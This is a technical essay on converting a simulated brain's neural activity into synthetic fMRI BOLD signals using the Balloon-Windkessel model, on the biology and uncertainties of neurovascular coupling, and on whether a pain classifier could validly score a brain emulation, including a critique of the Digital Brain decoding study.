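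Suppose that 80 percent of a voxel's neurons are excitatory, and a burn raises their average rate from 5 to 5.5 spikes per second, a relative change of 0.1. The other 20 percent are inhibitory, and their average rate rises from 8 to 13, a relative change of 0.625. The driving signal is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.205. Measuring changes relative to baseline matters because the blood flow equations are built for small numbers like this one. With the constants given below, entering a raw rate of 5 spikes per second as the signal would raise blood flow to thirteen times its resting level.

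### The Balloon-Windkessel model

Most modellers convert the driving signal to BOLD with a set of equations called the Balloon-Windkessel model. Stephan, Weiskopf and colleagues (2007) explain its two parts in *Comparing hemodynamic models with DCM*. Buxton and colleagues published the Balloon model in 1998 to describe how blood volume and oxygen depend on blood flow, and Friston and colleagues later added equations for how flow depends on neural activity. The balloon is the set of small veins just beyond the capillaries. These veins swell when more blood arrives.

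Two equations cover blood flow:

ds/dt = z − κs − γ(f − 1)

df/dt = s

Here z is the driving signal, s is a chemical signal that widens the vessels, and f is blood flow divided by its resting value. Neural activity raises s, and s raises f. The chemical signal decays on its own at rate κ, and flow above the resting level lowers s with strength γ.

The volume of blood in the veins, v, grows when more blood flows in than out:

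τ dv/dt = f − v^(1/α)

The outflow is v^(1/α), where α describes the stiffness of the vessels. With α = 0.32, outflow rises roughly with the cube of volume, so stretched veins empty quickly. The constant τ is the average time blood takes to pass through them.

The next variable, q, is the amount of deoxyhaemoglobin, the form haemoglobin takes after giving up its oxygen:

τ dq/dt = f × [1 − (1 − ρ)^(1/f)] / ρ − v^(1/α) × q/v

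The first term is the deoxyhaemoglobin arriving from the capillaries. The tissue extracts a fraction ρ of the oxygen at rest and a smaller fraction when blood flows faster. The second term is the deoxyhaemoglobin leaving with the outflow.

The last equation gives the BOLD signal as a fractional change, y, from its resting value:

y = V₀ [k₁(1 − q) + k₂(1 − q/v) + k₃(1 − v)]

V₀ is the fraction of the voxel that venous blood fills at rest. Deoxyhaemoglobin disturbs the scanner's magnetic field and weakens the signal, so the BOLD signal rises when q falls. The k₁ term describes the signal from tissue around the vessels, and the k₂ term describes the signal from the blood inside them. The k₃ term adjusts the balance between the two as the veins swell.

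The table gives the constants from *Bridging functional and anatomical neural connectivity through cluster synchronization*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| z | driving signal from neural activity | 0 at rest |
| s | signal that widens the vessels | 0 at rest |
| f, v, q | blood flow, venous blood volume, deoxyhaemoglobin | 1 at rest |
| y | fractional change in BOLD | 0 at rest |
| κ | rate at which s fades | 0.65 per second |
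| γ | strength of the feedback from flow | 0.41 per second |
| τ | time blood takes to cross the veins | 0.98 seconds |
| α | vessel exponent | 0.32 |
| ρ | share of oxygen extracted at rest | 0.34 |
| V₀ | resting venous blood volume | 0.02 |
| k₁ | 7ρ | 2.38 |
| k₂ | fixed | 2 |
| k₃ | 2ρ − 0.2 | 0.48 |

*Temporal Mapper* starts every region at rest and advances the equations in one-millisecond steps. The operators could do the same for each voxel of the emulation.

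### A worked example

If the driving signal stays at 0.205, the value from the burn above, every rate of change eventually reaches zero, and the equations can then be solved one after another.

Flow is no longer changing, so s = 0, and the first equation becomes 0.205 = 0.41 × (f − 1). Flow is therefore 1.5, a rise of 50 percent. Outflow must equal inflow, so v = 1.5^0.32, or about 1.14. The tissue now extracts 1 − 0.66^(1/1.5) = 0.242 of the oxygen, down from 0.34. Deoxyhaemoglobin settles at v × 0.242/0.34, or about 0.81. The three terms of the BOLD equation are 0.45, 0.58 and −0.07, which add up to 0.96. Multiplying by 0.02 gives a BOLD rise of about 1.9 percent.

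The active voxel has less deoxyhaemoglobin than at rest, because its blood supply has grown by half while its oxygen use has grown by only 7 percent. The surplus oxygen raises the BOLD signal.

The steady state also approximates the response to a burn of realistic length fairly well. After the driving signal switches on, flow in the model overshoots to 58 percent above rest at about six seconds. By ten seconds, which is how long the heat lasted in the 2013 experiments, flow is within one percentage point of its steady state of 50 percent above rest.

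The 1.9 percent figure is uncertain because it depends on the constants chosen. The classical k values assume a 1.5-tesla scanner, and Stephan and colleagues report that the original derivation of k₂ contained an error. The corrected value is 2ρ, which is 0.68 here instead of 2. This correction alone reduces the BOLD rise to 1.2 percent. With the same flow, the k values for 3-tesla scanners from *Adolescent maturation of cortical excitation-inhibition ratio based on individualized biophysical network modeling* give 1.6 percent. The defaults in the widely used software SPM12, which Novelli, Barnett and colleagues (2025) list in *Minimum‐Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function*, give 2.7 percent. *A General Description of Criticality in Neural Network Models* (2023) sets the resting oxygen extraction at 0.8. Using that value in the example, and changing k₁ and k₃ to match, gives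 1.0 percent.

One of these published sets of constants could therefore produce a BOLD response nearly three times as large as another from identical spikes. The choice of set has less effect on a comparison between a burn and warmth if operators use the same constants for both.

*Geometric constraints on human brain function* describes the Balloon-Windkessel model as a simple approximation to more detailed models, and uses it so that others can compare results. The model is still common. For example, Ziaeemehr, Woodman and colleagues (2025) use it to produce fMRI signals in *Virtual Brain Inference (VBI)*. Novelli and colleagues also analyse a newer model that drops the feedback from flow, the γ term, because this feedback disagrees with experiments. In the worked example, that term sets the rise in flow at 50 percent.

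In Maith and colleagues' variant, separate neural signals drive blood flow and oxygen use. An emulation could supply both, perhaps taking oxygen use from the energy its neurons would use and blood flow from its glial cells, if it has any. Separating the two can change the BOLD signal considerably. If the burn raised flow by the same 50 percent but oxygen use by 20 percent instead of 7, BOLD would rise by only 1.1 percent with the constants in the table.

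### From synthetic BOLD to a score

The operators now have a smooth BOLD curve for every voxel, with a value every millisecond. To match a scan, they keep one value every two or three seconds and discard the rest. Real scans usually go through several more steps. In Rosa and colleagues' experiment, volunteers watched a flickering checkerboard while a scanner recorded the brain in 34 slices every 3.06 seconds. The researchers corrected for head movement and for the slightly different times at which the scanner recorded each slice, fitted each brain to a standard template, blurred the images with an 8-millimetre filter, and removed slow drifts in the signal. An emulation has no head movement or scanner drift, so its operators can skip those corrections. They should keep the blurring, since researchers normally blur the maps they score.

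Synthetic images must be aligned to a template, the Montreal Neurological Institute's reference brain, because each NPS weight applies to a particular location in it. Brains differ in size and shape, so software stretches each brain image until its landmarks line up with the template's. If a synthetic image is misaligned by a few millimetres, the dot product multiplies some responses by the weights for neighbouring locations. The operators could calculate the stretching from an ordinary anatomical scan of the person whose brain they emulated and then apply it to the synthetic images.

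Researchers then fit the general linear model as they would for a person, with the usual delayed and smoothed prediction for the heat. The forward model and this prediction both contain assumptions about how fast blood responds, and these assumptions can differ. *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction* (2026) describes a simulated circuit of 11 brain regions in which the same neural activity produces three different BOLD signals, depending on whether the blood response peaks after 2, 6 or 10 seconds. Suppose the general linear model is built around a peak at six seconds, but the synthetic response to a ten-second burn peaks at ten. If we treat both as simple ten-second blocks, they overlap for only six seconds, and the voxel gets a value of 0.6 instead of 1. If this happened only in some regions, it would distort the pattern that the NPS is supposed to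 recognise.

The result is an activation map. Its score is its dot product with the NPS weights, counting only voxels inside the NPS map, as in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*. *Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants* also scored 17 successive maps covering about 30 seconds around each stimulus to trace the NPS response over time. The operators could compute the same curve for the simulation. If the synthetic response rose or faded at a very different speed from the human one, that would suggest a fault in the forward model. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) have already run nearly the whole chain on a much simplified simulation of a human brain, using the Balloon-Windkessel model to convert spikes into BOLD signals and then producing activation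 maps.

### Convolution with a fixed response curve

There is a shorter way to compute BOLD. The haemodynamic response function (HRF) is the BOLD signal that follows a single brief burst of neural activity. After its peak, the signal often dips below the baseline before recovering. Blinowska, Müller-Putz and colleagues (2009), in *Multimodal Imaging of Human Brain Activity*, place the dip at around 15 seconds and describe it as about a sixth of the size of the peak. Given a fixed HRF, h, the operators can skip the vessels and write

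y(t) = Σ h(u) × z(t − u)

The sum runs over all earlier moments, and u is the time that has passed since each one. In this operation, called convolution, each bit of activity adds a copy of the curve, scaled to the size of the activity. The Virtual Brain, a widely used platform for whole-brain simulation, offers both methods. So does the faster version that Martín, Zamora-López and colleagues (2024) present in *TVB C++*.

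Doubling the activity always doubles the BOLD signal under convolution, but not in the Balloon-Windkessel model. In the worked example, doubling the driving signal from 0.205 to 0.41 doubles the rise in flow from 50 to 100 percent, but raises BOLD only from 1.9 to 3.0 percent. Stephan and colleagues compared eight versions of the BOLD equation on scans of 12 people's visual areas. The best version was non-linear, used revised constants, and let the balance between the signals from inside and outside the vessels vary by region.

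For an operator, a more serious drawback of convolution is that the general linear model already contains a standard HRF. If the forward model uses the same one, the fit undoes the convolution, and each voxel's value is its average driving signal during the burn, times a constant shared by all voxels. The convolution corrects the timing, but the operator is still scoring neural activity, and the problem of units remains unsolved.

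The Balloon-Windkessel model does not solve that problem by itself either. With one set of constants for the whole brain, it compresses large responses but converts activity in the same way in the thalamus and the insula. The constants must differ between regions, as the real vessels do, to restore the scale on which Wager and colleagues fitted the weights. An emulation without blood vessels does not contain those constants, so they would have to come from scans of the original person or from averages over other people.

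### What the mapping destroys

Adding up the spikes of all the neurons in a voxel discards much of the detail an emulation provides, including which neurons fired. Suppose half of the neurons respond mainly to burns and half mainly to harmless touch. During a burn, neurons in the first group fire eight times a second and those in the second group fire twice. During a touch, the rates are reversed. The average is five spikes per second in both cases, so the driving signal, the synthetic BOLD and the voxel's contribution to the NPS score are identical.

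Blinowska and colleagues mention the related problem of whether fMRI can distinguish a small change in many cells from a large change in a few. An average firing rate can't distinguish them. If a million neurons each fire five times a second, raising all their rates by one percent and doubling the rates of just 10,000 of them both lift the average to 5.05. If a small group of specialised cells carried the pain signal, a slight rise in the firing of all their neighbours could produce the same average.

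BOLD also doesn't show which cell types changed their firing. The driving signal of 0.205 came from a small rise in excitatory firing and a larger rise in inhibitory firing. The excitatory neurons alone could have produced it by going from 5 to about 6.3 spikes per second, or the inhibitory neurons alone by going from 8 to 16.2. The first change would probably excite downstream regions and the second would quieten the local circuit, but both would add 1.9 percent to BOLD. The operators could give inhibitory cells a smaller weight in the driving signal, but many combinations of firing rates would still give the same total.

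The order of spikes is lost mainly because blood flow responds slowly to neural activity. Martín and colleagues describe the conversion to BOLD as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. In the equations above, a fluctuation in neural activity that repeats once a second affects blood flow about one percent as much as an equally strong but very slow change. At ten times a second, the figure is one hundredth of a percent. The synthetic BOLD is therefore practically the same whether one neuron fires five milliseconds before another or five milliseconds after it.

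The blood equations cause only part of this loss of information. Novelli and colleagues show that a linear version of the blood response has a stable inverse for a wide range of realistic constants, so someone with a continuous, noiseless BOLD curve could recover the signal that drove it. Keeping only one value every two or three seconds permanently removes most of the fast detail, and no calculation can recover the activity of individual neurons from their sum.

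A real scanner loses the same information, so losing it doesn't prevent synthetic BOLD from reproducing what the NPS measures in people. But the loss limits what the score can reveal. If pain in the emulation depended on which cells fired or when, two states with very different amounts of pain could have the same score.

### What the emulation must contain

This procedure requires each neuron's position in the original brain as well as its spikes, because the position determines which voxel the neuron belongs to. If synaptic activity drives the blood flow, the procedure also requires the positions of the synapses, since a long neuron can receive input several voxels away from its cell body. The classifier could not score a network that reproduced every connection but lacked this position data, even if the network behaved exactly like the person.

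The emulation must also produce the chosen driving variable. A model that reduces each neuron to a point can supply spike rates and total synaptic currents, but a realistic local field potential depends on where along the cell the currents flow. The operators also need to simulate a period of rest before the burn, because every variable in the Balloon-Windkessel model is relative to a resting level. If the emulation has no stable resting state, perhaps because it was never free of pain, the baseline will hide part of the response.

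Finally, the emulation has to include all the regions that the NPS weights. Some lie below the cortex, such as the thalamus and the periaqueductal grey, a small structure in the brainstem. Regions with negative weights matter too. In the three-voxel toy brain, leaving out the third voxel, whose weight is negative, shrinks the gap between the burn and warmth scores from 0.8 to 0.5. An emulation of the cortex alone would lack the thalamus and the brainstem, and no one could tell from its score that they were missing.

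## How well is the link between neural activity and blood flow known?

The Balloon-Windkessel equations give each voxel one driving signal and one chemical that widens its vessels. In a living brain, several kinds of cell act on the vessels, and some narrow them. An emulation could reproduce every spike and still produce the wrong synthetic BOLD signal if its forward model calculates blood flow from the wrong cells' activity.

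### How brain cells widen and narrow vessels

Most neurons in the cortex are excitatory and release glutamate. *The complex contribution of NOS interneurons in the physiology of cerebrovascular regulation* (Duchemin, Boily and colleagues, 2012) reports that glutamate does not widen isolated brain arteries, so excitatory neurons must affect blood flow in some other way, such as by exciting inhibitory interneurons, local cells that reduce the activity of nearby neurons. Some interneurons make nitric oxide, which can widen vessels up to about a third of a millimetre away, and activating just one of these cells can widen a nearby vessel. In the upper layers of the rat's somatosensory cortex, these cells make up about 7 percent of the inhibitory neurons, but 28 percent of those within 50 micrometres of a small vessel.

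Some of these interneurons also release neuropeptide Y, which strongly narrows vessels. Duchemin and colleagues suggest that it keeps the widening local and brief.

Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, also link neural activity to blood flow. Their branches surround the vessels, and a rise in calcium inside the astrocytes can make the vessels widen. Nerve fibres that release the neuromodulator acetylcholine also end directly on small vessels or on the astrocytes around them, in humans as well as rats. An emulation without glial cells or neuromodulators lacks these signals, so its forward model has to estimate their effects from spikes.

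### More blood with little extra firing

In *Key Aspects of Neurovascular Control Mediated by Specific Populations of Inhibitory Cortical Interneurons* (2019), Lee, Boorman and colleagues activated one type of interneuron at a time in anaesthetised mice. They bred mice with a light-sensitive channel either in the interneurons that make nitric oxide or in those that contain somatostatin, another signalling molecule. They shone blue light on the whisker area of the cortex for 2 or 16 seconds. A camera recorded changes in haemoglobin through the thinned skull, and an electrode recorded the firing of nearby neurons. The light had no effect in mice without the channel.

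Switching on the nitric oxide interneurons produced a robust rise in blood volume but hardly changed the firing the electrode recorded. Lee and colleagues think the firing changed so little because these cells make up only about 2 percent of the neurons in the lit area. If 2 percent of a voxel's neurons went from 5 to 15 spikes per second and the rest stayed at 5, the average would rise only to 5.2. A forward model driven by total firing would therefore predict a much smaller blood response than the mice showed.

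The somatostatin interneurons had a more complicated effect. During 16 seconds of light, firing rose by 6 percent near the surface of the cortex and fell by 5 percent deeper down. Blood volume rose at the centre of the lit area, but in 9 of 16 experiments it fell in the cortex around it. In those nine, the centre also had a second rise in blood volume that lasted about 20 seconds after the light went off. Firing was below its baseline for nearly all of that time, so total firing would predict a dip in blood volume there instead.

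Lee and colleagues used light to make many interneurons of one type fire together, which a burn may never do, and they chose light levels that gave natural-looking blood responses. Their experiment shows that these interneurons can drive blood flow, but not how much they contribute to an ordinary response. The operators of an emulation could weight each cell type separately in the driving signal, since they can tell the types apart, but they can't get the human weights from this mouse experiment. Duchemin and colleagues describe a large and a small kind of nitric oxide neuron. The small kind outnumbers the large kind by about 20 to 1 in primates but only about 2 to 1 in rodents, and researchers had not yet described how the small kind relates to blood vessels.

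Leaving such rare cells out of an emulation would change its neural activity as well as its synthetic BOLD. In *Type-I nNOS neurons orchestrate cortical neural activity and vasomotion*, researchers destroyed the large kind in part of the mouse somatosensory cortex. According to PsyPost's *A sparse population of neurons plays a key role in coordinating the brain's blood supply*, slow brain waves weakened and the two hemispheres became less synchronised.

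### Two populations that respond differently to arousal

Total firing has some use as a driving signal. Nunez-Elizalde, Krumin and colleagues (2022) recorded neurons and blood flow together in awake mice for *Neural correlates of blood flow measured by ultrasound*. Local firing, smoothed over about three seconds, closely predicted blood flow, and the firing of probable inhibitory neurons predicted it especially well.

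A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Brainwide blood volume reflects opposing neural populations* (Landemard, Krumin and colleagues), reports on mice drifting in and out of alertness. Some neurons (arousal-plus) fired more when a mouse became alert, and others (arousal-minus) fired less. The Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026) reports that the average firing rate of all neurons predicted blood volume poorly, but that the prediction improved markedly when the researchers modeled each population's relationship to blood volume separately.

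The two populations exist throughout the brain, but their proportions vary by region. The Transmitter's *Arousal neurons' activity explains brain's blood flow dynamics in mice* reports that arousal-plus neurons are more abundant in the thalamus, while arousal-minus neurons are plentiful in the secondary somatosensory cortex. The NPS has positive weights in both regions.

Suppose a burn makes every arousal-plus neuron fire two more spikes per second and every arousal-minus neuron two fewer. Suppose also that each arousal-plus spike adds 1 unit to the blood response and each arousal-minus spike adds 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model based on average firing could go wrong:

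| Region | Arousal-plus share | Change in average firing | Change in blood response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | 75% | +1 | +1.3 |
| Secondary somatosensory cortex | 25% | −1 | −0.1 |

The average-firing model would predict equal and opposite responses in the somatosensory cortex and thalamus, so with equal weights, the somatosensory cortex would lower the NPS score as much as the thalamus raised it. In the two-population model, the somatosensory cortex barely changes the score.

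Matteo Carandini, who co-led the study, told the Simons Foundation that researchers can now predict blood volume from neural activity in a "rock-solid" way, but can't work backward from blood to neural activity. This is encouraging for the operators of an emulation, who only need the forward prediction. However, his team measured blood volume with ultrasound, not BOLD, and nobody knows whether the result holds in people. The operators would also have to sort the simulated neurons into the two populations by watching them as the emulation becomes more and less alert. If its builders left out the neuromodulators that control arousal, this might not distinguish the two populations.

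A 2026 mouse study, *Modality-specific neurovascular coupling via layer-segregated arteriole networks*, raises a problem specific to pain. It compared gentle touch with direct activation of nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect harm, and found markedly different blood flow responses across the depth of the cortex. Its hypothesis was that blood flow depends on the type of input and the layers it reaches, as well as on the amount of activity. The operators hope to avoid many uncertainties by using the same forward model for a burn and for warmth. If the brain converts activity into blood flow differently for harmful and harmless input, using the same model for both could itself distort the comparison. A typical voxel covers much of the cortex's depth, so some of the difference may average out.

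### Does a stronger BOLD signal mean more activity?

In the earlier worked example, BOLD rose because blood flow increased more than oxygen use did. If flow increases by less, BOLD can fall even though neurons are using more oxygen. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 23 percent rise in oxygen use with only a 5 percent rise in flow, which would lower BOLD by 1.3 percent.

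Epp and colleagues measured how often BOLD and oxygen use disagree. They scanned 40 healthy people during mental arithmetic, an easy control task and rest, and 30 of them also recalled events from their own lives. Besides BOLD, they measured blood flow by magnetically tagging the blood on its way to the brain, and estimated the fraction of the blood's oxygen that the tissue extracted. They multiplied these two values by the oxygen content of the arterial blood to calculate each voxel's oxygen use.

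In the comparison of arithmetic with the control task, oxygen use fell in 31 percent of the voxels with a significant BOLD increase and rose in 66 percent of those with a significant BOLD decrease. Across all tasks, about 40 percent of voxels with significant BOLD changes were "discordant" in this way. A repeat with 10 people and matched voxel sizes also gave 40 percent. TUM's press release, *Why blood flow is not a reliable indicator of the brain's energy requirements* (2025), went further, stating that 40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity, but the study measured oxygen use, and only in the cortex.

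A 2026 reanalysis of the same data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty in metabolic estimates*, disputes the 40 percent figure. Epp and colleagues had classified each voxel by the sign of its typical change in oxygen use, without checking whether the change was reliably different from zero. If the true change is small and the measurement is noisy, the measured sign is nearly random. The reanalysis cites a simulation by Huth in which BOLD and oxygen use always changed in the same direction, but moderate noise made about 40 percent of voxels look discordant.

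The reanalysis covered the 38 people with complete data and classified a voxel only if its change in oxygen use was statistically significant:

| BOLD response | Oxygen use changed in the same direction | Oxygen use changed in the opposite direction | No significant change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Decrease | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |
| Both together | 17.4% | 5.4% | 77.2% |

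The journal eLife judged the case convincing in its assessment, although its reviewers had reservations. One pointed out that failing to detect a change in oxygen use doesn't show that there was none. Another asked whether the choice of statistical methods had lowered the number of discordant voxels or raised the share that couldn't be classified. The 40 percent figure can't be taken as a measure of how often BOLD changes in the wrong direction.

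The problem with BOLD decreases remains after the reanalysis. Epp and colleagues had also averaged over larger areas, which reduces noise. Oxygen use did not fall significantly in any of the nine areas where BOLD decreased, and it rose significantly in two. *Task-evoked deactivations* used positron emission tomography and found that glucose use rose in the posterior cingulate cortex during a demanding task, even though BOLD there was flat or falling.

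The posterior cingulate is one of the regions where the NPS has mostly negative weights. This does not undermine the NPS in people, because Wager and colleagues fitted the weights to BOLD itself, whatever caused it. It becomes a problem when operators have to compute BOLD from neural activity. In the Balloon-Windkessel model, oxygen use rises and falls with blood flow, so a lasting drop in BOLD always comes with a drop in oxygen use. If synaptic activity in the emulation's posterior cingulate rose during a burn, the model would predict a BOLD increase where a person might have a decrease, and the region would lower the pain score instead of raising it. Regions with positive weights are less affected by this problem, at least where a burn raises BOLD.

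Oxygen use is also only an indirect measure of spiking. Inhibition uses energy too, so a region could consume more oxygen while its output cells fire less. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI in the Human Brain* says that BOLD decreases could come from inhibition that narrows the vessels or from very large increases in neural activity, such as seizures. An operator can tell from the spikes which of these is happening, but still needs to know how the vessels would respond.

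### Differences between regions and people

Researchers disagree about how much the conversion from neural activity to blood flow varies across the brain. Landemard and colleagues attribute most of the apparent variation to the mix of arousal-plus and arousal-minus neurons, and hold that the same rule applies everywhere. The title of a paper by Rauscher, Fomin-Thunemann and colleagues, *The neurovascular impulse response function differentially reflects intrinsic neuromodulation across cortical regions*, suggests that the response itself varies with location and neuromodulation. If Landemard and colleagues are right, an operator could use one rule for the whole brain, provided the cell types are correct. If the response itself varies, each region needs its own response curve, and the curve may change with the emulation's state.

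Much of the best human evidence comes from the cortex, but the NPS also depends on deeper structures. Carandini told The Transmitter that in the mouse recordings, the coupling in the thalamus was the same as elsewhere. This surprised Alberto Vazquez, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, because cortical and subcortical regions contain different types of neuron. Epp and colleagues, however, cite animal work that found differences between cortical and subcortical small vessels. Applying a rule from the cortex to the periaqueductal grey in the brainstem would be a further extrapolation. Operators could allow more uncertainty there and check how much the total score depends on that region.

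Blood flow also differs between people. In Epp and colleagues' volunteers, grey matter blood flow averaged 44.5 millilitres per 100 grams of tissue per minute, with a standard deviation of 7.2, so someone one standard deviation above average had nearly 40 percent more flow than someone one standard deviation below. The Balloon-Windkessel model expresses flow relative to rest, so this difference matters only if it changes how strongly the vessels respond.

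A resting scan of the original person could help set the constants. The scan records BOLD but not the neural activity behind it, so any method that infers the blood response from it has to assume something about that activity, for example that it comes in brief bursts. Operators of an emulation could instead leave it at rest, compute synthetic BOLD with many sets of constants, and keep the sets that produce slow fluctuations like those in the person's scan. If the emulation's resting activity were wrong, though, they might keep wrong constants that compensate for the error.

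### Scoring the emulation with many forward models

Because so much is unsettled, operators should not rely on a single forward model. They could record the emulation's neural activity during a burn and during warmth, then convert both recordings to BOLD with a thousand different models. If the emulation has no blood vessels, the blood equations can't affect its neurons, so operators can reuse the same recordings for every model instead of running the emulation again.

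Each model would use a different plausible combination of driving variable, cell-type weights and vessel constants, some of which would vary between regions, and would produce one NPS score for the burn and one for the warmth. The raw scores would vary widely, since the choice of published constants alone can change the size of a BOLD response nearly threefold. The share of models in which the burn scores higher than the warmth would be more useful.

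In the previous section's two-voxel example, the classifier wrongly scored the warmth above the burn when given raw firing rates. With simulated BOLD, the result can depend on how the model converts spikes to BOLD. The burn scores higher only if an extra spike raises BOLD more than three times as much in the first voxel as in the second. If every plausible model puts that ratio between 5 and 20, the burn scores higher under all of them. If the plausible range runs from 1 to 20, the warmth scores higher under some.

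If nearly every model gives the same answer, the answer does not depend much on the assumptions the operators varied. If the answers vary widely, the score reflects the choice of forward model as much as the state of the emulation, and reporting a single number would be misleading. The operators could then look for the assumption responsible. For example, if the answer is the burn under models with a high weight for nitric oxide interneurons and the warmth under models with a low weight, that weight would be worth measuring in human tissue.

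Agreement among 990 of 1,000 models doesn't mean a 99 percent chance of being right, because the operators chose the ranges and the models may share a mistake. If all of them used total firing as the driving signal, all would miss a blood response like the one Lee and colleagues produced with nitric oxide interneurons, however many vessel constants the operators tried. The set should include models with different structures, such as one with separate arousal populations and one that lets oxygen use change independently of flow. Even these models would all start from the same simulated spikes, so if the emulation lacks the neuromodulators that would make a burned person more alert, they would all miss the same part of the response.

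## Has a decoder trained on real scans ever been applied to a simulated brain?

Nobody appears to have published a test of a pain classifier on simulated neural activity. Searches of PubMed and the wider web in October 2026 found none, though two recent papers report part of such a test. *BrainPilot* (2026) describes software that automates brain research. In one case study, the software trained a pain signature on volunteers in long-lasting experimental pain, froze the weights, and applied them to patients with back pain. Both the training and test data were real scans.

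*High-Fidelity 3D Simulator for Synthetic fNIRS Data Generation* (2026) generates artificial fNIRS recordings, which measure blood oxygen by shining near-infrared light through the scalp, and compares them with real recordings from a pain experiment. It simulates the measurement but not the neurons behind it. Leaving out artifacts made the simulated channels unrealistically similar to one another, which suggests that a perfectly clean synthetic signal may not resemble a real one.

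The closest precedent involves pleasant pictures instead of pain. Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai trained a decoder on one man's real activation maps. They then applied it to maps from a simulation of his brain, called the Digital Brain, and predicted how much he had liked 30 pictures.

### Building the Digital Brain

The Digital Brain has up to 86 billion neurons, about as many as a person has, and 47.8 trillion synapses. At full size it needs 14,012 graphics processors, which take 65 to 119 seconds to compute one second of brain activity. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, one of the simplest models that still produces spikes. Incoming signals raise its voltage, which leaks away between signals. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets.

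The team scanned one of its own members. It used an anatomical scan of his brain to assign neurons to 23,863 voxels in proportion to the grey matter in each. A diffusion scan, which traces nerve fibres from the movement of water along them, gave the probability of a connection between any two voxels.

The team had to borrow or assume all finer detail. Inside each cortical voxel, the wiring between layers follows measurements from the visual cortex of cats. Outside the cortex, each voxel contains one excitatory and one inhibitory population, connected at random, with no cell types specific to the thalamus or the amygdala. The diffusion scan also can't show which direction a fibre carries signals. Lu and colleagues acknowledge leaving out synaptic delays, learning and many kinds of receptor. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes the connectivity as educated guesses and puts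 the average at 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times too few.

No scan can measure the strength of a synapse, so the team tuned the strengths until the synthetic BOLD matched the man's real BOLD. They used data assimilation, which weather forecasters use to update a model with new observations. They ran the network for 0.8 seconds, the time between two scans, and converted each voxel's firing rate to BOLD with the Balloon-Windkessel model. They then compared the result with the real scan, adjusted the synaptic strengths to reduce the difference, and moved on to the next scan. They couldn't adjust every synapse separately, so they assumed that the synaptic strengths of neurons of one type in the same voxel (or in the same layer, in the cortex) follow a shared distribution, and estimated those distributions.

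While the man was at rest, the simulated and real signals correlated at 0.93, averaged over all voxels. The simulation lagged slightly behind the recording, so the team shifted the simulated signal by two scans before comparing the two.

### Predicting 30 ratings

For the picture task, the man lay in the scanner and saw each picture for three seconds. He then had four seconds to rate how pleasant he found it, from 0 to 10.

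The Digital Brain has no eyes, and Lu and colleagues had no suitable model for turning a picture into activity in the visual cortex. Instead, they took the man's BOLD signal from the calcarine cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and estimated what currents into the simulated calcarine neurons would reproduce it. The match between the simulated and real signals there exceeded 0.98. They then fed those currents into the model and let the activity spread, keeping the settings they had estimated at rest for all the other regions.

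The rest of the procedure resembles how an operator would use the NPS. The team fitted a general linear model to the real and simulated BOLD, which gave one real and one simulated activation map for each picture. They trained a LASSO regression to predict the man's ratings from the real maps, then applied the same weights to the simulated maps. The predictions correlated with his ratings at 0.575.

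A correlation of 0.575 accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings, and 30 pictures are too few to estimate it precisely. Lu and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.435 to 0.688, but the usual formula for 30 independent observations gives roughly 0.27 to 0.78. In an earlier paper from the project, in *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported a correlation of over 0.65 between the simulation and its biological counterpart in this kind of task. With so few pictures, the two correlations are compatible.

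The experiment shows that a decoder trained only on real activation maps can be given maps computed from a whole-brain simulation and predict better than chance. It is much less clear that this accuracy comes from the simulation itself.

### How the pictures got in

The simulation received currents that the team had reconstructed from scans of a man looking at the picture, not the picture itself, so the input already contained whatever information about the picture his visual BOLD signal carried. If his visual cortex responded more strongly to pictures he liked, the simulated visual cortex would too, because the team had fitted it to match his. A decoder that relied on those voxels would predict his ratings about as well from the simulated maps as from the real ones, even if the rest of the simulated brain were missing.

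Two controls would help separate the model's contribution from the input's. The team could run the decoder on the calcarine voxels alone to see how much accuracy the other regions add. They could also scramble the long-range connections. If the predictions were just as good afterwards, the man's own wiring would not be contributing much.

Lu and colleagues also trained the decoder on the real maps from 30 trials and tested it on simulated maps of the same 30 trials, and they describe no pictures held back for testing. A regression with thousands of voxels and only 30 maps can easily fit coincidences. For example, the man's attention may have wandered during the twelfth picture, his visual signal may have jumped, and he may have happened to rate that picture a 9. The regression may then associate such a jump with a high rating. The simulation reproduces the jump because the team fitted it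 to the same scan, so the decoder again predicts a high rating. The coincidence would not help predict ratings of new pictures. Wager and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on people left out of the fitting.

The 0.93 correlation at rest needs similar caution. The team corrected the synaptic strengths each time a new scan came in, then reran the model with the resulting series of strengths. The high correlation shows that the team could make the model follow a recording by repeatedly adjusting it, which is a weaker result than the model producing realistic activity without those corrections.

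The same circularity would make a pain score uninformative. Suppose the operators have scans of the original person during a burn, with an NPS score of 1.5, and during mild warmth, with a score of 0.7. If they tune the emulation until its synthetic BOLD matches both sets of scans, the NPS will give it the same scores, because they have copied the activation maps. This would happen even if the simulated neurons did nothing that neurons do in a person in pain. The score is evidence about the emulation only if a simulated burn on the skin produces the pattern in an emulation that was not fitted to scans of that burn.

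### Different networks with the same BOLD signal

Fitting to BOLD also leaves most of the network undetermined. The resting session produced 400 images of 23,863 voxels each, or about 9.5 million values. The full model has 49.5 trillion parameters, about five million per measured value. Estimating shared distributions makes the problem solvable, but only by assuming that the neurons in each group differ at random.

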